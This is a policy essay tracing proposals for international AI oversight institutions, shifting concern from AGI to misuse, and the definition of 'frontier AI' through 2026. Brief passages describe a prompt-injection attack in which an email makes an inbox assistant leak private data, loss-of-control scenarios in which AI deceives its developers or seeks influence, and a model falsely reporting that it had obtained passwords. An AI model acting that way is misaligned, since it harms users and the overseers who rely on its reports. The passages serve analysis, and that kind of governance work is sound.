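The proposal by Ho and colleagues does not closely match the usual description of the 2023 proposals. They put "frontier AI" in the names of two institutions, but define "advanced AI" in a footnote as systems that are "highly capable and general purpose", which is too vague for an official to apply. They also mention testing before release in a footnote, where they list risk assessments "before training or deployment" among several possible protocols. They give no numerical threshold. They cite Yonadav Shavit's scheme for verifying limits on training only in passing, when they mention that states could detect large training runs by overseeing data centres and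 that intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder.

Trager and colleagues take their definition of frontier models from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which defines them as foundation models capable enough to threaten public safety. Applying this definition requires some form of testing, because a regulator has to know what a model can do. They mention a strict cap on training compute as one way for regulators to manage the risk from unusually large models, and argue that a well-designed cap would affect only the leading companies because training at that scale is expensive. They also suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with an identification number for each chip. Their basic scheme of certificates and trade restrictions could work without the cap or the register.

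Government testing institutes are the least common of these ideas in the 2023 proposals. Ho and colleagues mention the United Kingdom's planned Foundation Model Taskforce as something that might grow into an international research effort. Trager and colleagues want more countries to have capable regulators. Neither group centres its design on a network of national testing institutes.

Agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people wrote them. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both detailed designs. Five of the eleven people who proposed the four institutions also helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same month. OpenAI's founders thanked one of the five, Miles Brundage, in their post, along with Jade Leung, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. The appearance of "frontier AI" in several places in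 the summer of 2023 therefore did not mean that several groups had arrived at the concept independently.

### What existed by late 2026

The scientific panel, one of the oldest ideas, was also the most successful. After the Bletchley summit, governments backed a report on the science of AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the eleven researchers who had proposed the Commission on Frontier AI. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers had the final say over the text. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the most important documents line by line. The safety report is therefore closer to the less formal panel that Ho and colleagues had suggested as an alternative.

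The UN now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus. This probably makes the report more credible to governments that disagree with each other, but it may also delay warnings. According to Xinhua, the panel recognised that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act.

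The panel advises governments and has no regulatory powers. Its subjects include health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as the most capable models. Members serve for three years and plan a fuller report for 2027. They found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, as The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports. This is a problem for the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, because these countries would have to rely heavily on the international organisation to monitor companies for them.

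No worldwide body can inspect AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complained that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that no multilateral arrangement existed for evaluating training runs. British and American government institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asked why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. His argument overlooks a regional exception that began soon after he wrote, in August 2026, when the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, including by evaluating models itself. The Commission answers to a union of states, but its rules apply only to models on the EU market.

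Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would lead to agreement on their organisation's structure within six months, which would have been May 2024 counting from Bletchley. More than two years later, politicians were still asking for something similar. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It was initially endorsed by 22 leaders, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They wanted companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that would write standards, help with verification and convene governments whenever a system passed one of several capability thresholds.

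Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Like OpenAI's founders in 2023, the leaders did not say what the thresholds should be. The United States and China did not sign. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, so an institution without them would have little to inspect.

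In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The organisers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. A UN official told the summit that high-income countries had about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while low-income countries had only six.

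The participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists set up shared regional pools of AI chips, to give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. This proposal is similar to the Frontier AI Collaborative but more modest, since it would share the hardware and leave each country to find or build its own models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Chips alone will not achieve that in a country with few engineers, and Ho and colleagues had much the same doubt about the collaborative.

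## From the arrival of AGI to the misuse of existing models

When Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed their watchdog in 2018, they were worried about whoever built the first AGI and did not consider the customers of AI companies. By 2023, companies had released general-purpose models to millions of people, and several of that year's proposals started from the worry that some of these people would use the models to make weapons, break into computer systems or spread disinformation.

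*Frontier AI Regulation* gives four examples of dangerous capabilities. A model might let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving people. In the first three, somebody uses the model to do harm. Only the fourth resembles the earlier concern about AGI, and it doesn't depend on anyone winning a race to build it. Ho and colleagues also worried about misuse, including malware that keeps changing its form, and about accidents, since companies have more reason to put more capable systems in charge of important tasks.

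Not all the earlier designs were about AGI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith were already concerned about bias and loss of privacy from systems in everyday use, but not about customers asking a chatbot for help with a weapon.

### A watchdog or a product standard

If the danger is the arrival of the first AGI, a watchdog needs a list of the serious projects, a way to tell how close each is to AGI, and the power to stop any of them. It can ignore nearly everybody else. It also has to act before the AGI exists, because afterwards may be too late.

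Regulating misuse is different work from watching for AGI. Suppose a company's chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to make a weapon. If the chatbot's safeguards stop 95 of them, five get through. If the same safeguards wrongly refuse one in a thousand of the other users, they turn away about 100,000 people with innocent questions, perhaps including pharmacists and chemistry students. A watchdog looking for AGI might not object to this company at all, but a regulator concerned with misuse would want to know both error rates and how the company responds when somebody gets around the safeguards. This work is closer to regulating medicines or cars than to inspecting a secret programme, and it continues for as long as people use the product.

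The regulator doesn't have to watch all 100 million users, because it can set rules for the few companies that develop the models. This works best while the models stay on the companies' own servers. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that models may spread quickly, which would let people get around the safeguards. If many more people could also afford to train dangerous models, as Ho and colleagues thought possible, the regulator would need to find out who was training what. The older watchdog would have had much the same job, but with far fewer programmes to find.

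Ho and colleagues argued that misuse needs international rules because both AI products and the effects of their misuse cross borders. A country with excellent rules for its own companies could therefore still be harmed by a model developed elsewhere. The same is true of computer viruses, yet states have never set up an international agency to license software. The case for an agency also depends on how severe the harm from AI could be.

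Some of the less ambitious designs of 2023 were well suited to products already in use. According to *International AI Institutions*, Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory with a standard database of incidents and a register of crucial AI systems. Bak-Coleman and others wanted an expert panel to study search engines, online banking and social media as well as large language models, with enough leverage to persuade companies to share data. A database of incidents is useful when regulators can learn from many small failures how to prevent a large one, so it would be much less useful against an AGI whose first failure did irreversible damage.

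### The 2018 report on malicious use

The concern about misuse was at least five years old by 2023. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They considered only intentional harm from technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They deliberately left out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups, which was the main concern of Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy that same year.

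Brundage and colleagues argued chiefly that AI could reduce the skilled labour needed for an attack. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, so attackers reserve it for valuable targets. If software could do the research and writing, unskilled people could attempt it and skilled attackers could target many more victims. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had already built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target and got many people to click on a link. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case in which real attackers had used AI.

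They also expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic voices. Both forecasts held up well. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, reports that criminals were already using AI to write phishing messages and imitate the voices of trusted contacts.

Several remedies from 2018 also resemble later ones. Brundage and colleagues asked whether a central provider could let customers use an AI system without giving them its technical details, which would allow wide use but make abuse harder. They also asked whether anyone could feasibly monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI. They raised these as research questions and did not design an international institution to deal with them. Writing on AI governance had therefore already covered misuse before 2023, when the concern was still largely new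 to proposals for international AI institutions.

Some contributors to the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also worked on the 2023 proposals. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Brundage and Allan Dafoe worked with Lewis Ho on *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which outlined four international institutions.

The kind of AI that people could misuse had changed since 2018. Brundage and colleagues mostly imagined a separate tool for each crime, such as one program that imitates a voice, another that finds flaws in software, and a third that steers a swarm of drones. In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. They discussed chemical and biological technology as an earlier case from which AI policy could learn. By 2023, one model could write the phishing message, help debug the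 malware and answer questions about chemistry, although its developer had not built it for crime. Brundage and colleagues foresaw something like this in their conclusion, which described future systems with a "just add your own goals" property. They considered such systems a long-term possibility, but by 2023 researchers could try early versions themselves.

### The evidence cited in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* supports its case for regulation by describing an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Ho and colleagues cite the same experiment.

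It was a good demonstration that a system built for medicine can serve the opposite purpose. But the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. The system was also a narrow model, not a large language model or other general-purpose model. *Frontier AI Regulation* excludes narrow models from its definition of frontier AI and suggests that more targeted rules may suit them better. Its proposed rules would therefore not have covered this system, even though the paper's most alarming figure comes from it.

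The UK government's paper partly answers this objection. A general-purpose model can operate a specialised tool on a user's behalf, so it might let untrained people use software that only experts could use before. If so, the danger comes from the narrow model, and the language model makes it easier to use. This was plausible in 2023, but the experiment with toxic molecules did not test it.

The second study, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), did involve a language model. Three researchers built a system that could search the internet and control an automated laboratory remotely. According to *Frontier AI Regulation*, they found that in some cases the system would plan and carry out viable ways to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons. They withheld their data, code and prompts because of safety concerns, which was sensible but made the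 result hard for outsiders to check.

The study also showed which requests a system would carry out after experts had set it up. It did not show whether the system would help a person without training, or whether it would help more than a search engine. The UK government pointed out in October 2023 that studies had not yet controlled for web search, so it was unclear whether the models added anything. It described their effect on biological and chemical risks as still limited and noted that experts disagreed about how large the risk would become.

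The evidence on cyberattacks and disinformation was similar. Users of hacking forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them rewrite malware in other programming languages, but the UK government thought current models gave attackers only limited help, partly because the models often made things up. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that defenders might gain more than attackers from AI that finds flaws in software, if they can repair the flaws before attackers exploit them. People who tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones were right only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. But disinformation written by people was already cheap, so the savings from AI may not have mattered much.

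*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, but said that regulators should prepare for the next generation. The evidence of 2023 therefore still supported a forecast, as it had in earlier proposals about AGI, but the forecast was better supported because people could examine the predecessors of the models expected to be dangerous.

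### Loss of control in the texts of 2023

The older fear persisted alongside concern about misuse. OpenAI's founders wrote their proposal about superintelligence, and the UK government's paper has separate sections on misuse and loss of control. The paper describes two ways people might lose control. They might hand over more and more decisions to AI because of economic or political competition, until those decisions become hard to take back, or AI systems might actively try to gain influence. According to the UK government, many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility.

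Some of the same rules could help with both misuse and loss of control. A regulator that examines a model for knowledge of weapons can also examine whether it deceives its users. But product standards apply mainly when a company offers a product, and a model that deceived its developers might do harm inside the company before any customer had used it. People who took loss of control seriously therefore still had a reason to want oversight of development itself. The 2023 letters calling for a pause or a limit on training make more sense as a response to this concern than to misuse such as phishing.

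### What later evidence shows

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison with web search that had been missing in 2023. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

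The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to mean anything, and it doesn't suggest that the models helped much.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with language models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each one. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical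 task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models also made frequent mistakes, which a novice may not know enough to notice. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so a regulator who relied on those tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a beginner in a laboratory.

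The trial is a poor guide to the worst case because the participants did not have to find their own laboratory or materials, and developers have released much more capable models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the greatest risk from frontier models. One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used language models.

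The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic sold the product involved, and outsiders could check little of its account. If the account is broadly right, it fits the 2018 forecast that AI would let attackers do more with the same labour. It fits less well with the 2023 fear that AI would turn amateurs into experts, since these attackers were professionals. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers used models on its servers, which is an advantage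 of the central access that Brundage and colleagues had asked about.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Brundage and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2018, when they asked whether trusted organisations could share offensive security research only among themselves.

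The ratings for biology and chemistry were more cautious. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because a well-equipped team of specialists can recognise a wrong answer and use a right one, while a beginner may be able to do neither. Companies rate their own products against thresholds they wrote themselves, so a regulator should not rely on these ratings alone. Still, in 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* could not point to any released model that appeared to pose a severe risk to public safety, and three years later a leading developer had given its own model the highest rating for cyber risk.

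### Superintelligence in the diplomacy of 2026

The older vocabulary returned at about the same time. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

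An incident channel is much weaker than a watchdog over the leading AI programmes, because it lets two governments warn each other but gives neither the right to inspect the other's laboratories. It could still help with either danger, since a government might need to report that criminals were misusing a model or that a developer had lost control of one.

The American government soon began using the term "superintelligence". Four days after the announcement, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. In 2023 OpenAI's founders had wanted an international agency for superintelligence but not for existing models. That distinction was harder to defend by September 2026, when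 OpenAI was releasing a model it had rated "Critical".

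## "Frontier AI" as a category

In 2023, people who wanted special rules for the most powerful AI models needed a name for those models. "AI" was too broad, since it also included spam filters, and "AGI" described systems that did not exist. By September, a widely read paper, an industry body and a British government taskforce all had "frontier" in their names, though not all with the same meaning.

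### The phrase before 2023

People have long described advanced technology as "frontier technology". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, cites a 1955 example about guided missiles from the Oxford English Dictionary. "Frontier AI" began to appear in news reports around 2018, and several of the early ones were Chinese. That March, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic articles in the blog's search were from 2019, by Chinese researchers writing about medicine and finance. The finance article counted expert systems as frontier AI, although these rule-based programs were decades old.

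In these examples "frontier" meant little more than "advanced", and it usually described research rather than particular models. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that people were calling the foundation models behind chatbots "frontier AI" as early as 2018. That is probably an overstatement, since the term "foundation model" dates only from 2021.

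Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in *Frontier AI Regulation*, from July 2023. Only four of its 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth had worked for it as a contractor.

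Neither of them was quite right. The phrase was in print in 2018 with no apparent link to OpenAI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and others published in May 2023, defined it before the July paper, which quotes that definition in a footnote. OpenAI did help to spread the term by publishing the July paper on its website and co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later that month. Stilgoe's complaint about the industry's influence on the agenda does not depend on who coined the phrase.

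### The July 2023 paper

The paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors made potential danger part of the meaning of "frontier". It defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Most of the paper explains how a country might regulate them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why these models need rules of their own. Developers may not know what a new model can do. They also cannot fully control how people use it after release. For example, an attacker can email hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads their inbox, and the assistant may then send the attacker private data. Finally, models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month, researchers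 at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.

"Frontier AI Regulation" argues that regulation should begin during development, because a model can be stolen before its release. It proposes that governments and outside experts develop safety standards, and that regulators get information from companies through reports, audits and whistleblowers. Enforcement of the standards could range from voluntary certificates to fines or licences. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. Licences to develop something are less common, but experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before testing, and most American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register and accept inspections. The paper acknowledges that licences might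 be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

The results of a risk assessment would determine how a company could release its model:

- If the model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, the company can release it without further restrictions under these rules.
- If assessors find no severe risk but remain unsure, the company monitors the model closely for perhaps a year and does not give the weights to risky parties.
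- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the company restricts who can use the model and for what. An assistant that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape a vaccine, would fall into this group.
- If the company cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model and considers deleting it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that regulation has drawbacks. Licences could entrench the companies that get them, governments could abuse their new powers, and regulators who depend on companies for expertise might end up serving them. Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. To prevent this, a country could apply its rules to any model used there, wherever the developer is based.

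The paper was written mainly with the United States in mind and leaves the form of an international regime open, mentioning a standard-setting body and trade agreements as possibilities. A month later, Robert Trager, one of its authors, and his colleagues proposed a specific form, a scheme for certifying countries that used the paper's definition of frontier AI. The definition therefore entered the design of international institutions from work on national regulation.

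### Danger, capability and novelty

The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded on 26 July 2023, defined frontier models differently, as large general models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. When the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce in September, it defined frontier AI by danger, in words that match a July blog post by Anderljung and two of his co-authors. In October, its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit instead defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.

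"Exceed" and "match or exceed" can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose company A releases the best model in the world in January, and company B releases an equally good one in March. The British definition of October covers both models. The forum's covers A's model, at least until its release makes it one of the existing models, but never B's, which only equals A's. The definition that Shevlane and others gave in May requires a model to be close to or above the average of the most capable models and also to differ from other models, for instance in scale or design. It would cover B's model only if that model differed in such a way. The danger definition covers both models or neither, depending on what they might help people do.

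Frontier AI also differs from several neighbouring categories. AGI is a fixed level of ability, while the frontier in the British or industry sense moves whenever somebody builds a better model. Transformative AI is AI that changes society profoundly, so nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until it has had that effect. Foundation models include small, weak models as well as the most capable ones. The European Union's "high-risk" category depends mainly on use, so a simple program that helps the police to assess suspects could be high-risk, while a frontier model used to write birthday cards might not be.

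A single frontier for all AI would have made less sense in 2018, when the leading systems included programs that played Go and programs that translated text, and there was no obvious way to say which was more advanced. Large language models do many of the same tasks as one another, so testers can rank them. In this respect the category reflected a change in the technology, although the phrase was older.

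### Four difficult cases

California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, covers foundation models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The table compares its definition with the three from the second half of 2023.

| Definition | Protein-folding model | Leading model from two years ago | Small model adapted for a dangerous task | New leading model that tests find harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
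| *Frontier AI Regulation*: could be dangerous | No | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Possibly | Only until the tests reassure regulators |
| Frontier Model Forum: exceeds the leaders | No | No | No | Yes, at first |
| British government, October 2023: matches or exceeds the leaders | No | No | No | Yes |
| California, 2025: compute above a limit | No | Yes, if above the limit | No | Yes, if above the limit |

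Protein-folding models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins very well but can do little else, so none of the definitions covers them. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for leaving out narrow models because someone who builds a model to find toxic chemicals can foresee the harm, which makes it easier to hold the developer liable. That argument doesn't work well for AlphaFold, whose developers had harmless aims. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023, thought that advanced models of this kind could pose serious risks but left open how to regulate them.

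A model that led the field two years ago is no longer at the frontier in the ordinary sense, but it may have become more dangerous, because users keep finding ways to get better results from existing models, such as asking them to reason step by step or giving them a search engine. The danger definition handles this case best. However, Toner and Fist point out that it would eventually cover many models far behind the leaders, which is not what most people understand by "frontier". This could matter in court, because *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that judges in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning. A company could argue that its old model was not a frontier model, especially if the law did not define the word.

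The small model is also a problem for the danger definition. According to a footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a foundation model counts as frontier AI if somebody could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in just one field, so the original model would qualify before anybody misused it. If small models turned out to be easy to make dangerous by fine-tuning, regulators might have to include many freely available ones. The definition also requires a model to be "highly capable", which might exclude them, but the paper doesn't specify how capable.

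Whether a new but harmless model should count as frontier depends on what the category is used for. Including it is a small burden if the company only has to report its test results, but having to apply for a licence could delay a safe product by months. In that case, a rule based on danger would be fairer.

### Testing to find out whether to test

A more basic problem with the danger definition is that a company may not be able to tell whether its model could have dangerous capabilities without testing it. If a law required companies to test frontier models for such capabilities, a company might have to run the test to find out whether the law applied.

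*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges the difficulty. Its definition uses the word "could" so that the rules can apply before anybody knows that a model is dangerous, and it advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might be. They could start by looking for models trained with a very large amount of compute. This is sensible, but in practice the rules would cover a model because it was advanced, even though the reason for having them was danger. Some of the paper's authors preferred to make this explicit by defining frontier AI as development that aims at new and broad capabilities.

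The paper's appendix considers other ways to define the category and finds none fully satisfying. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list would not show which planned models will have them, and the regulator might keep adding to it until it burdened ordinary development. Alternatively, the regulator could exempt every model weaker than the best one already shown to be safe. The category would then shrink as regulators learned more. But it is hard to know in advance which of two models will be weaker, because a model trained with less compute may have better data or a better algorithm.

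*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) describes a more promising approach from American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of the chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list counts as new, and a company needs permission to manufacture it even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Similarly, a law could define frontier models as those that regulators do not yet understand, and a model would leave the category once they understood it.

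This would be harder for AI than for chemicals. A chemical is either on the list or not, but companies often update their models, and someone has to decide which changes are large enough to make a model unfamiliar again. *Legal Considerations* therefore predicts that the law would need either a measurable proxy for unfamiliarity or a regulator authorized to classify models.

Toner and Fist also preferred to define the frontier by how advanced a model is. They thought the main problem was uncertainty about how the most advanced models would develop, and that governments should begin by collecting information. Timothy Fist co-wrote the July paper, so their conclusion is not independent of it, but it shows that support for the danger definition was weak even among people who had worked on it.

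It seems best to decide whether a company must test a model by how new and advanced the model is, and whether the company may release it by the danger the tests find. *Frontier AI Regulation* already bases the release decision on four levels of risk. An older model would also need retesting, because it may have gained abilities since its first assessment. The paper suggests a lighter version of the assessment about every three months.

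### Objections to the word

Stilgoe's main objection was that "frontier AI" drew attention away from harms that were already happening. He thought the risks on the Bletchley agenda were mostly imaginary and that governments should discuss people's actual hopes and fears about AI. The day before the summit, he and others planned to discuss subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate impact of AI. Making Science Public quotes a similar argument from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. He thought that looking for risks that might never exist distracted from the many systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour, women and disabled people.

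Supporters of frontier regulation mostly agree that these harms matter. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls for urgent action on the risks of current systems and presents its own proposals as one part of AI policy. Toner and Fist say that harms such as discrimination and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced models, so regulating only the frontier would neglect them. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for work on the most advanced current models but warns against focusing only on those models.

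This is a good answer to the charge that frontier rules would replace other rules, but a weaker one to Stilgoe, who was complaining about the agenda of a two-day summit, where time spent on one subject is lost to others. His description of the risks as mostly imaginary has held up poorly, since in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, one level above the "High" it had given an earlier model that February. Evidence of cyber risk still does not help someone whom a prejudiced system has turned down for a job.

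*AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors and their effects on policy, lists "frontier" alongside "tool", "animal" and "slave". Schneier and Sanders object to the frontier metaphor because, they argue, the idea of a frontier gave powerful people in American history an excuse to take what they wanted. In the 1840s, Californian gold miners trespassed on public land and were allowed to keep their claims. AI companies, they say, similarly train models on copyrighted material without knowing whether the law allows it. They also point to the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process data, including descriptions of extreme violence.

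These are serious complaints about how companies behave, but Schneier on Security offers no evidence that the word "frontier" made the behaviour more likely. The essay also cites internet companies that ignored taxi and hotel laws, but the phrase "frontier AI" played no part in that. The July paper also used the word to argue for restrictions. Making Science Public pointed out at the time that "frontier" can suggest either pioneers or danger, and compared it to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit.

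There is better evidence that definitions in general affect policy. Maas reports in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that the definition of "AI research" analysts choose can change which country seems to be ahead. He also cites a study by Krafft and colleagues, which found that policymakers tended to define AI by comparing it with humans, and AI researchers by its technical functions. Krafft and colleagues suspected that the human comparison might direct policymakers' attention towards future threats. By that reasoning, "frontier AI" might keep their attention closer to the present than "AGI" would, though still on the most advanced models.

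### A category for laws

"Frontier AI" is a more practical category than "AGI" because a regulator can apply it to a company's next model. A law on AGI would have had nothing to regulate in 2023, and companies could have argued for years about whether their latest model qualified. According to Maas, people tend to think of "real" AGI as always just around the corner and rarely as already in use. He adds that this vagueness makes it hard to write duties for specific companies that are neither too broad nor too narrow.

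Toner and Fist discuss one such duty, registering frontier models. A developer would have to register a model before anyone could legally use, buy or sell it. The developer would tell the regulator how much compute the model needed, what kind of data it learned from, how it performed in tests and how the company managed the risks. The regulator would decide what to publish, since some of the information could help rivals or hackers. The watchdog that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed in 2018 would have needed much of the same information about AGI programmes, but their proposal had no comparable way to decide which companies had to provide it.

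Talking about "frontier AI" instead of "AGI" makes it easier to overlook the question of whether to build AGI at all. Maas argues that "AGI" can be a useful term in public debate even for people who doubt that anyone will build it, because several leading companies say it is their goal, and the public can ask whether it wants them to pursue it. A rule on frontier models applies to one model at a time, and each may be only slightly more capable than the last, so a regulator could approve every model without anyone having decided whether to build the final system.

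Lawmakers soon adopted the category, though often under other names. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 referred to "dual-use foundation models" and defined them twice. The first definition, which was close to the one in the July paper, covered large foundation models that were good at tasks posing serious risks, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons, or that somebody could easily modify to be good at them. The second was a compute threshold that applied until officials wrote something more detailed. Companies could apply the threshold without testing for danger, but the two definitions were inconsistent. The first required training on broad data, while the second set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a large protein model could meet the second definition and fail the first. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

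The EU's AI Act has a category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", separate from its high-risk uses. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training compute is above a threshold, but the European Commission can also add models below it, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users. A model could therefore come under stricter rules partly because many people use it, which none of the 2023 definitions allowed for.

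California uses the word "frontier", but its definition fits the ordinary meaning of the word least well of these. It mentions neither danger nor how a model compares with the leading ones, so a model above the limit remains a frontier model even after better ones have made it obsolete. It is also the simplest of these definitions to apply.

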